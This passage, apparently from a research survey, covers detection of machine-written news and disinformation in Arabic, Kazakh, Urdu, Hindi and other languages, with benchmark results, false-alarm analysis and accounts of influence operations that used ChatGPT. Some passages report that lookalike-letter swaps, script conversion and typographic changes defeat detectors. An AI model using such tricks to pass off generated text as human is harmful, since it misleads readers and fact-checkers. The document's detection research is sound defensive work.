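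Machine-written fakes may be less effective in languages that models write awkwardly. In *AI 'News' Content Farms Are Easy to Make and Hard to Detect* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2024), Italian speakers judged whether a person or a machine had written the continuation of a news text. The machine was an early version of Llama trained mostly on English, and they were right 73.7% of the time. After the model was trained further on 40,000 Italian articles, accuracy fell to 64.2%.

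Among 100 machine texts from the different versions of the model, the researchers found 21 with unnatural Italian, 18 with grammatical errors, 8 that switched into another language and 46 with no obvious language problem. Even an old model trained on little Italian could therefore often produce text that passes as human-written, and more training on a modest amount of news improved it. The same approach might not work for a language with few news articles to train on.

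Whether English words suggest a machine author also depends on the language. Machine texts in several of the languages that Wang, Xing and colleagues studied contained stray English. In one of the Arabic news collections, however, the journalists occasionally used English terms, while GPT-4o wrote entirely in Arabic. An Arabic reader who treats an English word as a sign of a machine could therefore mistake a journalist's article for a machine's.

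Arabic readers probably differ most from English-speaking survey panels in how they respond to dialect. If a post is presented as coming from a shopkeeper in Casablanca but uses Levantine words, Moroccan readers have good reason to doubt that the shopkeeper wrote it. The mistake doesn't show that a machine wrote the post, since a person writing from Beirut could make it too. A fake newspaper article in Modern Standard Arabic avoids the problem because it doesn't use dialect.

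## How well automatic detectors work in Arabic and across languages

Detectors can use differences between human and machine writing that readers miss, such as how often a text repeats a common word. The best detectors label more than 99% of Arabic texts correctly when the test resembles their training data, but similar detectors can do little better than chance on an unfamiliar genre. Most tests in Arabic measure only whether a detector can tell if a person or a machine wrote a text, so a text it flags as machine-written may still be true.

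### Training a classifier on examples

Most detectors are classifiers that researchers fine-tune on texts already known to be human-written or machine-written. The detector gives each text a score between 0 and 1, where a high score means "probably machine-written", and flags every text above a threshold, normally 0.5.

If a classifier such as XLM-RoBERTa was trained on little Kazakh before fine-tuning, it has a poor basis for telling ordinary Kazakh phrases from odd ones, and a few thousand labelled examples may not make up for that. Its fixed list of tokens also favours languages with more text. It splits words in other languages into more pieces, so less of an article fits within its 512-token limit. Lucas and colleagues suspect that these two problems explain much of the gap between languages in BLUFF.

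### Measuring how predictable a text is

The other main method needs no machine-written examples. It relies on the fact that models mostly choose probable tokens, while people make less probable choices more often. A detector can therefore run a text through a language model, called the scoring model, and record the probability that the model gave to each token before seeing it. The usual summary is perplexity:

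perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Suppose a language model assigns the four tokens in a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The text's perplexity is 2.8, roughly the same as if each token had been one of three equally likely options. If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.02, 0.25 and 0.01, perplexity rises to 14.1. The detector flags texts as machine-written if their perplexity is below a threshold.

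Perplexity alone is a crude test, because a text on an unusual subject has high perplexity whoever wrote it. Binoculars corrects for this by using two related models. It divides the text's perplexity by a measure of how unexpected one model's predictions are under the other. An unusual subject raises both numbers, so it changes the ratio less. Fast-DetectGPT checks whether the text's tokens are more probable than the alternatives a model could have put in their place.

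All of these methods depend on a scoring model trained on enough text in the language. A model trained on little Kazakh gives low probabilities to nearly every Kazakh word, whether a person or a machine wrote it, so the gap between human and machine texts shrinks. The Kazakh study *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* measured this with AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random machine text a higher score than a random human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Binoculars scored 0.931 with Google's Gemma 4 as the scoring model, 0.664 with Meta's Llama 3.2 and 0.509 with Alibaba's Qwen3.

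Part of Gemma's lead may come from being related to Google's Gemini models, which generated much of the machine text. A cleaner comparison used mGPT, a small multilingual model, before and after further training on Kazakh. The extra training raised Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC from 0.808 to 0.849.

A detector can also mistake human writing for machine writing if its scoring model was trained on that text. A Wikipedia article in the training data, for example, is easy for the model to predict, so the detector may label it machine-written. In Arabic, long quotations from the Quran could cause the same error, since the text appears on so many websites.

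### The largest Arabic test

ALHD, the collection by Khairallah and Zubiaga, contains 405,456 texts, a quarter of them written by people. The human texts come from six existing collections, two each of news, social media posts and reviews. The news is in Modern Standard Arabic. The reviews and posts include dialect, and one collection of tweets covers Algerian, Egyptian, Lebanese, Moroccan and Tunisian Arabic.

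GPT-3.5 Turbo (OpenAI), Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) and Command-R (Cohere, a Canadian company) each wrote a new text for every human one. The researchers told the models to match the original's topic, dialect and approximate length without paraphrasing it. For the detector tests, the researchers kept one machine text per human text, so guessing would be right half the time.

One study compared ten fine-tuned classifiers, including XLM-RoBERTa and several built for Arabic, with five older programs that mostly count words and word pairs. In some tests, it left one or two of its six datasets out of training.

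| Test texts | Fine-tuned classifiers | Word-count programs |
|---|---|---|
| New texts from all six collections | 97.3% | 89.4% |
| Tweets from a collection kept out of training | 98.9% | 87.6% |
| News, with both news collections kept out of training | 61.7% | 54.6% |

*Average accuracy*

The classifiers had trained on a different collection of tweets from the one used to test them. For the news test in the last row, they had not trained on any news. The larger version of AraBERT, a classifier from the American University of Beirut, scored highest on that test, with 77%. Google's multilingual BERT scored 53%.

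News seems to have been the exception. The fine-tuned classifiers averaged 90.2% over all ten tests, and so about 92% on the seven not in the table. Those seven include tests that held out both social media collections or both review collections.

The news test changed the length and register of the texts as well as their genre. A typical news article had about 350 tokens, whereas typical posts and reviews had between 45 and 131. The news was also formal and contained no dialect, while the training texts were partly dialectal. The test therefore can't show which difference made the detector perform worse. Training on the full collection instead of a tenth of it raised average accuracy only slightly, from 89.2% to 91.1%.

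Khairallah and Zubiaga also asked six language models whether a person or a model had written each text. Jais, the Arabic-English model, was right 62% of the time. When given eight labelled examples first, its accuracy fell to 51%, and the others did no better than chance. A chatbot's answer is therefore weak evidence for a journalist checking whether AI wrote an article, although larger current models might do better than these fairly small ones.

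ALHD doesn't show whether detectors can recognize texts by unfamiliar models, because every detector was trained on texts by the same three models that wrote the test texts. Al-Shaibani and Ahmed tested their detectors on unfamiliar models, and the detectors sometimes missed most of the machine-written reviews.

### False alarms in Arabic news

In one task of the 2025 AraGenEval competition, teams had to decide whether a person or a machine had written each Arabic news article. They received 4,798 labelled articles for training, 500 for development and 500 for the final test. *PTUK-HULAT at AraGenEval Shared Task* (Duridi, Jaber and Martínez, 2025) describes the system that came fourth, a fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa. It scored an F1 of 0.85 on the development articles and 0.78 in the final test.

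The team's published precision, recall and accuracy are enough to work out the number of mistakes. Each set contained 250 human-written and 250 machine-written articles.

| Program | Articles | Machine articles caught | Human articles wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa, large | Development | 242 | 30 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, base | Development | 218 | 43 |
| AraELECTRA | Development | 228 | 221 |
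| XLM-RoBERTa, base | Final test | 212 | 80 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, base, with an added layer | Final test | 167 | 41 |

The fourth-placed system wrongly flagged 80 of the 250 human-written articles (32%) as machine-written and missed 38 machine-written ones. A second version, with an extra layer meant to track word order more closely, halved the false alarms but missed 83 machine-written articles.

AraELECTRA, a classifier made for Arabic, flagged 91% of the machine-written articles in the development set, but it also flagged 88% of the human-written ones, so its high recall is misleading. The larger XLM-RoBERTa performed best of the group, but the team left it out of the final test because it needed too much computing power.

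Duridi and colleagues think differences between the sets of articles may explain the lower final score. The training articles averaged 486 words and the final ones 239, and the two sets also contained different amounts of English.

Aljaloud and colleagues' BERT classifier for Arabic government news had a smaller drop in accuracy, from 84.3% on unseen articles to 77.3% on posts from X. It also did worse on other kinds of text. All its human examples were official news, which tends to be formal and full of set phrases, so the classifier may have partly learned what official prose looks like and could do worse on a newspaper's own reporting. The 77.3% isn't comparable with the 61.7% in ALHD because the training texts, models and classifiers were all different.

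### Diacritics and other marks

Diacritics, the marks for short vowels, can also make detectors mistake human writing for machine writing. In 2023, Hamed Alshammari and Ahmed El-Sayed examined this by testing GPTZero, a commercial detector, and OpenAI's classifier on AIRABIC, a set of 500 human texts from 41 sources and 500 texts by GPT-3.5 Turbo. Khairallah and Zubiaga describe the set as a mix of book and news texts in modern and classical Arabic, in versions with and without diacritics. Duridi and colleagues cite this work for the finding that detectors do worse on human texts with diacritics.

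The likely reason is that the marks change the text the detector receives. The word كتب has three characters, while كَتَبَ has six, because each mark is a separate character. A token list built from ordinary newspapers may contain the plain word but not the marked one, so the detector splits the marked word into fragments it has rarely seen. Its score for such a text may depend little on whether a person or a machine wrote it. People are most likely to write the marks in religious texts, poetry and children's books, so false alarms would occur mainly in these.

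Removing diacritics before analysis is an obvious remedy. According to Duridi and colleagues, Alshammari's group reached almost 99% accuracy this way with classifiers trained on texts by ChatGPT and Google's Bard. In Duridi and colleagues' own AraGenEval experiments, however, cleaning the text made results worse. Their cleaning also removed punctuation and repeated letters and merged variant letter forms, so any of the four steps may have caused the drop. The drop suggests that their detector relied partly on typography, which a deceiver can easily change.

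Arabic writers can also stretch a word with a stroke called *kashida*, which changes its look but not its meaning. A detector that wasn't trained on stretched words could make the same kind of error on text that contains them.

### BLUFF and the gap between languages

BLUFF, the multilingual collection by Lucas and colleagues, covers 78 languages and keeps questions about truth apart from questions about authorship. Its 201,279 items fall into four kinds:

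- human-written texts, collected through fact-checking organisations
- machine-generated texts, which a model rewrote completely or changed heavily
- mixed texts, in which a model made light or moderate changes to a human article
- machine translations

The kinds overlap, as Lucas and colleagues note on the project's website, because a mixed text can also exist in translation.

Detectors had four tasks: to label a text true or fake, to label it true or fake and identify the kind of author, to tell human texts from machine texts, and to name which of the four kinds a text was. Lucas and colleagues trained each classifier once on English alone and once on all the languages. They compared results for 20 high-resource languages with those for 58 low-resource ones. The table shows macro-F1 for mDeBERTa, a multilingual classifier from Microsoft.

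| Task | English training, high-resource | English training, low-resource | All languages, high-resource | All languages, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True or fake | 96.1% | 88.0% | 98.3% | 90.4% |
| True or fake, with author (8 classes) | 63.5% | 53.3% | 59.2% | 64.0% |
| Human or machine | 87.2% | 83.0% | 84.1% | 89.5% |
| Four kinds of author | 76.4% | 59.9% | 75.3% | 77.5% |

Detectors lose up to 25.3% in F1 on low-resource languages, according to the abstract. This is the largest gap in the study, measured in percentage points, and it comes from one older classifier, XLM-100, which was trained on English and fell from 53.5% to 28.2% on the eight-class task. When the task was only to separate human-written from machine-written text, the largest gap for any fine-tuned classifier was 12.4 points.

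Training on all the languages closed most gaps and reversed those for authorship. A newsroom working in Urdu would therefore probably benefit more from some labelled Urdu examples than from a detector with an excellent record in English. Identifying the exact kind of author remained hard, and the detectors often confused mixed texts with fully machine-generated ones, since the two differ only in the amount of editing.

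Lucas and colleagues class Arabic as high-resource, and Urdu, Hindi, Tamil, Telugu and Kazakh as low-resource, so their averages for low-resource languages don't include Arabic. Yet in the true-or-fake task, classifiers transferred worst to languages in Arabic script. Classifiers trained on languages in Latin script averaged 77% on languages in Cyrillic and 47% on those in Arabic script.

The detailed scores for Arabic are a reason to doubt that the language itself is so difficult. After training on English, three of the ten classifiers had a macro-F1 of exactly 49.9% on Arabic, while LaBSE, a model from Google, scored 99.6%. A classifier that gives every text the same label gets a macro-F1 of 33% if half the texts have that label, but almost 50% if nearly all of them do. The repeated 49.9% suggests that almost all the Arabic test texts had the same label, and that the three classifiers gave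 that label to every text.

The authorship scores for Arabic are just as erratic. mDeBERTa scored 94.1% after training on English but 72.4% after training on all the languages, although the additional languages should have helped. Averages over many languages are more reliable here than the result for any single language.

BLUFF also draws heavily on two sources. Propaganda Diary supplied 64% of the human-written items, and CNN supplied the starting articles for 49% of the machine-made ones. A classifier could therefore score well at identifying authorship by learning what each source writes about.

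### Human writing wrongly flagged in Kazakh

The best evidence on false alarms comes from Kazakh. For *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, Mansur Ozaman collected 3,811 human passages from encyclopedias, news, other websites and student essays, all written before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. He compared them with texts by language models, including KazLLM and Sherkala, which were built for Kazakh.

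He tested five free, downloadable detectors, all trained on English. He also tested Binoculars and his own fine-tuned classifiers.

| Detector | Human passages flagged | Human 50-word excerpts flagged | Machine passages caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMR | 81.4% | 14.2% | 52.2% |
| Desklib | 59.3% | 82.0% | 68.6% |
| Fakespot | 25.5% | 87.6% | 35.2% |
| OpenAI (for GPT-2) | 11.8% | 9.9% | 19.6% |
| HC3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
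| Binoculars with Gemma 4 | 0.8% | 3.0% | 50.3% |
| mDeBERTa, threshold of 0.5 | 7.6% | 24.4% | 100.0% |
| mDeBERTa, adjusted threshold | 0.8% | 1.0% | 98.8% |

TMR flagged human passages more often than machine ones. HC3 flagged nothing, so it had no false positives. To test the five English detectors as favorably as possible, Ozaman then reset each threshold to flag only 1% of a separate set of human Kazakh passages. None caught more than 1.3% of the machine texts.

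The fine-tuned mDeBERTa almost always ranked machine texts above human ones (AUROC 0.998), but at the usual threshold it flagged nearly a quarter of short human excerpts. The machine texts in its training data were shorter than the human ones, so it had apparently learned to associate shortness with machine writing. Resetting the threshold on 391 human passages reduced false alarms from 76 to 8 per 1,000 full-length human texts.

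The reset classifier, trained on texts by four international models, caught at least 96.8% of passages from each international model tested, including two it hadn't trained on. It caught only 47.1% of KazLLM's passages and 62.7% of Sherkala's. Both are small models derived from Llama 3.1, so their size or origin may explain the low rates better than their Kazakh training does. Still, an Arabic detector trained on GPT and Gemini might also miss text from Jais or ALLaM, which someone could easily use instead.

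Changes of script caused more trouble. Kazakhstan plans to move from Cyrillic to a Latin alphabet, and when Ozaman converted machine-written texts to the new alphabet, mDeBERTa caught none of them. Converting the texts back before analysis raised detection to 99.0%. Replacing a tenth of eligible Cyrillic letters with Latin ones that look the same cut detection from 99.0% to 63.3%, and converting these back also restored it. Flagging every text that mixes the two alphabets would wrongly flag 5.2% of the human passages.

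Ozaman, a native speaker, checked 52 of the human passages in the final collection and judged only 33 to be sound. Most of the others were broken or cut short, and five read like machine translation. The false alarm rates therefore apply to Kazakh text as it appears online rather than to clean prose.

### Less complete evidence for Urdu, Hindi, Telugu and Tamil

Ammar, Hadi and Butt (2025), in *AI-Generated Text Detection in Low-Resource Languages*, compared 1,800 Urdu texts from literature, Wikipedia, the BBC and other news outlets with 1,800 versions reworded by GPT-4o mini, Gemini and the Chinese model Kimi. Their best classifier, again mDeBERTa, was 91.3% accurate. One clue was that sentence length varied about three times as much in the human texts as in the machine ones.

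The reported accuracy is probably too high because the researchers cut texts longer than 450 characters into overlapping pieces before dividing the pieces between training and testing. A classifier could train on one piece of an article and then be tested on the next, which contains some of the same words. Ali and colleagues avoided this problem in their four-class Urdu study by setting test items aside first.

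It is also unclear how often the classifier mislabeled human writing as machine-written. It made about 67 mistakes on 767 pieces, 424 of them written by people. The share of human pieces it wrongly flagged could be anywhere from zero, if all the mistakes were on machine-written pieces, to 16%, if all were on human ones.

*IndicDetect* (Devalla, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a more demanding test of detectors in Hindi, Telugu and Tamil. It covers academic writing, news, creative writing and film reviews, with machine texts by GPT-4.1, Qwen-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2. When the team used fixed instructions, nearly all the machine-written academic texts in Telugu began with almost the same sentence, so a detector could have scored well by recognising that opening. To avoid this, the team took four keywords from each human text and had the model write about those.

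They also altered the machine texts in seven ways, such as translating them into Chinese and back, adding spaces, introducing spelling mistakes and replacing words with synonyms. Trained classifiers did well on familiar material. Methods based on how predictable a text is did much worse when the text came from an unfamiliar model or had been altered. The alterations hurt detection most in Hindi, although it has more text online than Telugu or Tamil, so the amount of text in a language doesn't by itself determine how well detectors work.

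Devalla and colleagues mainly report AUROC and macro-F1, neither of which measures the share of human texts wrongly flagged. Only the Tamil human texts were limited to those published before 2022, so some of the "human" Hindi and Telugu news could be machine-written, and a detector that correctly flagged it would be marked as raising a false alarm. Every text had at least 400 tokens, so the results don't cover short posts, where the Kazakh classifiers raised most of their false alarms.

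### Why near-perfect scores don't carry over

A test set made from the same sources as the training data has the same incidental patterns. In the Kazakh collection, 86% of human passages contained a digit, compared with 28% of machine passages from the models used in training. Ozaman built a simple program from 23 surface measures, such as punctuation, digits and the spread of sentence lengths, and it reached an AUROC of 0.979. A detector can therefore score almost perfectly on such a test set without learning anything that holds for all machine writing. Asking the model for exact figures removes one of the detector's best clues, much as better instructions removed the clues that annotators had used in Arabic news.

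A detector can perform poorly outside its training data for two reasons. The clues it learned may be missing from the new text, as happened when English detectors were tested on Kazakh, and then no threshold will help. Or the clues may still be there, but all the scores shift. Suppose a detector trained on reviews gives human reviews scores around 0.1 and machine reviews scores around 0.9. If formal writing raises its scores, human news might get about 0.7 and machine news about 0.95. The detector still ranks every machine article above every human one, for an AUROC of 1, but with a threshold of 0.5 it flags them all as machine-written and is right only half the time on an evenly split test set.

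Something like this probably happened in ALHD, where much of the failure on unfamiliar news seems to come from a badly placed threshold. The fine-tuned classifiers had an average AUROC above 0.98 over the ten tests, so even if they were perfect on the other nine, their AUROC on unfamiliar news must have been at least 0.8. With an AUROC that high, a well-placed threshold would normally label more than 70% of texts correctly, rather than 61.7%. Khairallah and Zubiaga suggest a different explanation, that news is hard because machine-written news resembles human news in style.

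Detectors also lose accuracy in larger multilingual tests. In the competition described in *GenAI Content Detection Task 1* (Wang, Shelmanov and colleagues, 2025), the organisers' own XLM-RoBERTa detector was 95.2% accurate on texts like those in its training data, but 74.7% accurate on the final test. That test had 151,425 texts in 15 languages, including Arabic texts, the reworded Urdu news of Ali and colleagues, and texts in six languages absent from training, such as Kazakh. The winning team reached 79.6%, and only seven teams beat the organisers' detector.

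The organisers tested the detector on MULTITuDE, where it was 84.7% accurate. Labelling every text as machine-written would have been more accurate, because 89% of the texts in MULTITuDE are machine-written.

Detectors of false news also tend to do worse on datasets they weren't trained on. When Lucas and colleagues tested classifiers trained on BLUFF on 28 other datasets of true and false content, the best macro-F1 was 67.3%, although several of the classifiers had scored above 90% on BLUFF itself.

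If a detector still generally scores machine-written texts above human ones, a few hundred local texts written by people can be enough to correct its threshold. An Arabic newsroom could run the detector on articles it published before ChatGPT existed and set the threshold so that only 1% of them are flagged. It would need to do this separately for short and long texts, and for dialect if it handles dialect. The threshold would still be approximate. Ozaman calculates that with 391 passages, a threshold meant to flag 1% of human texts will usually flag between 0.4% and 2.6%.

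## What has been observed in circulation

False alarms can also distort estimates of how much machine-written text is in circulation. In *Beyond speculation*, Macko, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) made what they call the first comprehensive estimate for real disinformation, flagging roughly 1% to 3% of the texts in each of four collections as machine-written. AI companies and social media platforms have also exposed campaigns that used language models, including one that produced comments in Persian. We can learn little about Arabic from either kind of evidence.

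### Scanning existing collections

The main collection, MultiClaim, contains social media posts in many languages that repeat claims professional fact-checkers have examined. It runs to March 2024. The other three collections cover elections and war, and not everything in them is false.

| Collection | Contents | Share flagged as machine-written |
|---|---|---|
| MultiClaim | Posts matching fact-checked claims | 0.93% in 2021, 1.85% in 2023 |
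| FakeNews | English articles on US elections, 2023 | 3.27% of fake items, 2.61% of real ones |
| FIGNEWS | Facebook posts in five languages on the war in Gaza, October 2023 to January 2024 | 3.16% |
| USC-X | Posts on X about the 2024 US election | 0.9% |

Macko and colleagues used two detectors, both fine-tuned from Google's Gemma 2. One was trained on news and social media posts from MULTITuDE and a related collection, MultiSocial, and the other on data from the multilingual GenAI competition. Because such detectors often misjudge unfamiliar material, the team counted a text as machine-written only if one detector gave it the maximum score of 1.0 and the other gave it a score above zero.

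By this count, the share of machine-written posts in MultiClaim doubled between 2021 and 2023. The timing fits ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Each year had about 25,000 posts, so the increase amounts to roughly 230 more flagged posts. In USC-X, the share rose from 0.44% at the start of the series to 2.39% in November 2024, the month of the election.

Macko and colleagues also compared the average score that each detector gave to posts from different years, without using a threshold. Between 2021 and 2023, the average rose from 0.04 to 0.05 for one detector and from 0.27 to 0.36 for the other. From this, they estimate that models generated "at least 1.5% to 15%" of the 2023 posts. The range is wide because the detectors disagree. The second detector's average was already 0.27 in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so a lot besides machine writing evidently raises its scores. A change in the topics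 or length of posts could also have raised the averages, so "at least" seems too confident.

Honest writers use models too. In FakeNews, where GPT-4 labelled articles real or fake and people reviewed the labels, the detectors flagged almost as many of the real articles as of the fake ones. In MultiClaim they flagged 1.36% of the posts rated false and 0.76% of those rated true, but the second figure represents only about six of 786 posts. Macko and colleagues accept that their results don't show models being used much more for disinformation than for legitimate purposes. A person may also have written a flagged post and used a model to translate or polish it.

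### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

The share of texts that a detector flags is rarely the share that machines wrote, because missed machine texts lower the figure and false alarms raise it. If *p* is the true share of machine-written texts, then

flagged share = recall × *p* + false positive rate × (1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

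Suppose a detector flags 4% of a collection, and its recall is 80% and its false positive rate 2%. The true share is (0.04 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or about 2.6%. In a collection of 10,000 texts, the numbers would look like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written | 205 | 51 | 256 |
| Human-written | 195 | 9,549 | 9,744 |
| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

People wrote nearly half of the flagged texts. The estimated share of machine-written texts also depends heavily on the false positive rate. If that rate is 1%, the true share is 3.8%. If it is 3%, the share falls to 1.3%, and at 4% there may be no machine-written texts. An error in recall matters less here. If recall is 60% instead of 80%, the estimate rises to 3.4%.

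Macko and colleagues used a simpler correction. Their detection flagged 1.85% of the 2023 posts. In tests on labelled texts, at least 93% of flagged texts were machine-written, so they took 93% of 1.85% and concluded that models had written or modified at least 1.7% of the posts. But at least half the texts in each test were machine-written, so the 93% doesn't apply to MultiClaim, where machine-written texts are rare.

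The published tests also give recall and false positive rates. Putting them into the formula produces quite different answers.

| Labelled test set | False positive rate | Recall | Corrected share, 2021 | Corrected share, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI | 0.25% | 51.9% | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| MULTITuDE | 0.93% | 74.4% | 0% | 1.3% |
| MultiSocial | 1.08% | 49.9% | Below 0% | 1.6% |
| MIX | 4.76% | 69.2% | Below 0% | Below 0% |
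| SemEval | 5.79% | 98.5% | Below 0% | Below 0% |

MultiSocial is probably the best match, because it also consists of social media posts. Its corrected share of 1.6% is close to the team's 1.7%, but this is partly luck, because the machine posts that the detectors missed roughly cancel out the human posts that they wrongly flagged. At these error rates, only about 43% of the flagged posts would be machine-written, so they would be a poor source of examples of machine-written fakes.

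A negative share is impossible, so the error rates in the last two rows can't apply to MultiClaim. If the detectors wrongly flagged 5% of human posts there, they would have flagged about 5% of the posts in 2021 instead of 0.93%. The older posts are therefore a better guide to false alarms than any of the labelled tests. If people wrote everything in 2021, all 0.93% were false alarms. If the detectors also made such mistakes equally often in 2023, the true share of machine-written posts that year is between 0.9% and 1.9%, depending on which test's recall is right.

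This estimate still assumes that the 2021 and 2023 posts are alike. It would be somewhat higher if some of the posts flagged in 2021 really came from machines, such as translation software. On the available figures, models probably wrote or modified one or two percent of these posts in 2023, and the share may well have grown since.

### Languages and platforms

The share of posts that detectors flagged differs a lot between languages. Among languages with at least 1,000 posts in MultiClaim, Polish had the highest share, at 4.7%, followed by French at 4.2%. English and Spanish had the most flagged posts, but also far more posts overall. In FIGNEWS, the detectors flagged more than 10% of French posts and about 4.7% of English ones, but under 0.5% in each of Arabic, Hebrew and Hindi.

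The Arabic figure is low because of the detection method. On labelled tests, the detector trained on GenAI had wrongly flagged more than 10% of human texts in Arabic, German, Italian and Russian, so Macko and colleagues ignored its maximum scores in those languages. An Arabic post could be flagged only if the other detector was certain, while a French post could be flagged if either was. This rule avoids many false alarms but probably also misses more machine-written posts.

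We don't know how many machine-written Arabic posts the rule missed, because the paper gives no recall for Arabic alone. If the rule caught one in ten and raised no false alarms, a flagged share of 0.5% would mean that models had written 5% of the posts. If it caught half, the true share would be 1%. Arabic posts may therefore have been machine-written less often than French ones, about as often, or conceivably more often.

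The high French figure may instead be inflated by false positives, since a language could pass the team's check with a false positive rate as high as 10%. French scored high in both collections, so either French posts contain more machine writing or the detectors tend to flag human-written French by mistake. Comparing French posts from 2021 and 2023 would help separate the two explanations, and the same comparison would be useful in Arabic.

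Language may also explain why, in FIGNEWS, the detectors flagged 5.11% of posts labelled as biased against Israel but 3.13% of those labelled as biased against Palestine. If more of the first group were in French, the difference could appear even if both sides used models equally often.

Rates differed less between platforms. In MultiClaim, the detectors flagged 0.64% of posts from Twitter (now X), 1.29% from Facebook and 1.5% from Instagram as machine-written. The rate for Telegram was just over 1.7%, but this represents at most 17 texts because the dataset has fewer than 1,000 Telegram posts. Posts on X are usually shorter than posts on Facebook, and detectors handle short texts differently, so these gaps may not reflect how often people used models.

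### Invented journalists from Iran

Investigators at AI companies don't have to rely on detectors, because they can see what users asked a model to write. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 8, 2026) described an Iranian operation that the company named "Bogus Bylines". Its operators invented seven journalists and offered articles under their names to online publications.

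Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the operators wrote their instructions mainly in Persian. They used ChatGPT to improve long articles, draft letters to editors, write social media comments and prepare internal reports. The articles were in English and mostly about the conflict between the United States and Iran, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

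OpenAI found almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, published between July 2025 and October 2026. They became more frequent after war broke out between the two countries in 2026. Most of the invented journalists supposedly lived in the United States, but OpenAI said the outlets were "around the world" (quoted in The Straits Times, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted*, 2026). OpenAI didn't name the outlets, but Bot Mutiny says NPR, the American public broadcaster, identified two: the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where staff don't review posts before publication, and the British site Middle East Monitor.

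One of the outlets had almost two million followers on Facebook in August, but nobody has published a count of how many people read the articles. The operation's comments were in English and Persian, and included more than two dozen bursts of hostile Persian replies to posts by Iran International, a Persian-language television channel based in Britain. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) reports that most of the comments got only a few likes, many of them from the operation's own accounts.

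OpenAI rates campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far a campaign's material spreads. It put the articles in Category 4 and the comments in Category 2. In their own reports, the operators overstated the reach of their comments by counting all views of the posts they had commented under, whether or not the viewers had read the comments.

Nobody has publicly identified the people responsible. OpenAI says the activity looked like the work of a company running influence campaigns for clients. One of the invented names, "Michael Harrison", had already appeared in an Iranian campaign that Meta stopped in March.

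It isn't certain how many of the articles were fake news in the strict sense. They carried invented bylines, but the published accounts don't list false claims in them, and some may have been ordinary opinion. The articles were also not purely machine-written, since ChatGPT revised drafts that the operators supplied. Darren Linvill, who studies such campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR that AI helped the operators produce language that "looked and felt and read authentic". In this case the model seems to have been most useful to Persian speakers who wanted to pass as Americans.

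### Other campaigns

An earlier Iranian operation, STORM-2035, worked in a similar direction. In August 2024, OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* reported that the operation had used ChatGPT to write comments in English and Spanish, as well as articles for five websites posing as American news outlets, some progressive and some conservative. OpenAI found no sign that people shared the articles on social media, and rated the operation at the low end of Category 2. The operators later returned, and OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) describes them giving instructions in Persian and posting the resulting English and Spanish comments on X, from accounts that claimed to belong to residents of the countries under discussion.

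*Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an earlier case in which a Chinese actor used ChatGPT to write long Spanish articles criticising the United States, and mainstream outlets in Latin America published them. Some of the bylines named a Chinese company.

The campaign that OpenAI rates highest, a Russian operation in Latin America called "Dark Clark", used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to its operators' superiors. OpenAI exposed it alongside the Iranian case and placed it in Category 5. The operators also used ChatGPT for fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. They ran a supposed research centre whose local employees produced most of its original content themselves and apparently didn't know whom they worked for. Some of the operation's false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

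| Campaign | Operator | The model's main tasks | Language of the text | Known reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bogus Bylines", articles | Unidentified, in Iran | Revising articles, drafting letters to editors | English | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets |
| "Bogus Bylines", comments | The same | Writing comments | English and Persian | Few likes, views or replies |
| STORM-2035, 2024 | Iranian | Writing articles and comments | English and Spanish (comments) | No sign of people sharing the articles |
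| Articles in Latin America | A Chinese actor | Writing long articles | Spanish | Publication in mainstream outlets |
| "Dark Clark" | Russian | Internal reports, some fake documents | Not stated | Fact-checks and official denials |

In these cases, getting a story into a real publication mattered more than producing a lot of text. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that OpenAI's investigation reached the same conclusion, since false stories placed in established media seemed to reach more people than fake social media accounts did. People could plant stories in newspapers long before language models existed, and OpenAI says both of its October cases closely resembled older operations.

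Meta's disclosures are more relevant to less-studied languages, but they give less information about whether people or machines wrote the text. An Iranian network linked to STORM-2035 posed as female journalists and targeted Azerbaijan and Turkey, according to SC Media's *Meta takes down covert propaganda networks*. A Chinese network used AI-generated personas to reach people in Myanmar, Taiwan and Japan. Meta removed it, including 157 Facebook accounts, before it had built a real audience, according to the company's *Q1 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025). In March 2026, Meta reported another Iranian network targeting Azerbaijan, with 367 Facebook accounts and 360 Instagram accounts (Novruz, 2026, *Meta removes Iran-linked network targeting Azerbaijan in latest threat report*).

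Meta says it finds AI in virtually every influence network it disrupts, according to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026). That does not necessarily mean that models wrote what these accounts posted, since AI can be used in many ways. The Record describes an Iranian network on Instagram with AI-generated profile photos of invented journalists and commentators. In the campaign that Axios covered, about 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the network's meme pages, and memes depend on pictures as much as on words.

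None of the campaigns described here is known to have published machine-written Arabic, Urdu, Hausa or Swahili. This is only weak evidence that no such campaigns exist, because OpenAI alone says it has exposed 30 covert operations in two and a half years, and other companies publish their own investigations. We also can't infer a campaign's language from its target. A Russian operation described by OpenAI (2025) ran websites posing as news outlets in Africa, but a site for African readers may well be in English or French.

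### Where company reports fall short

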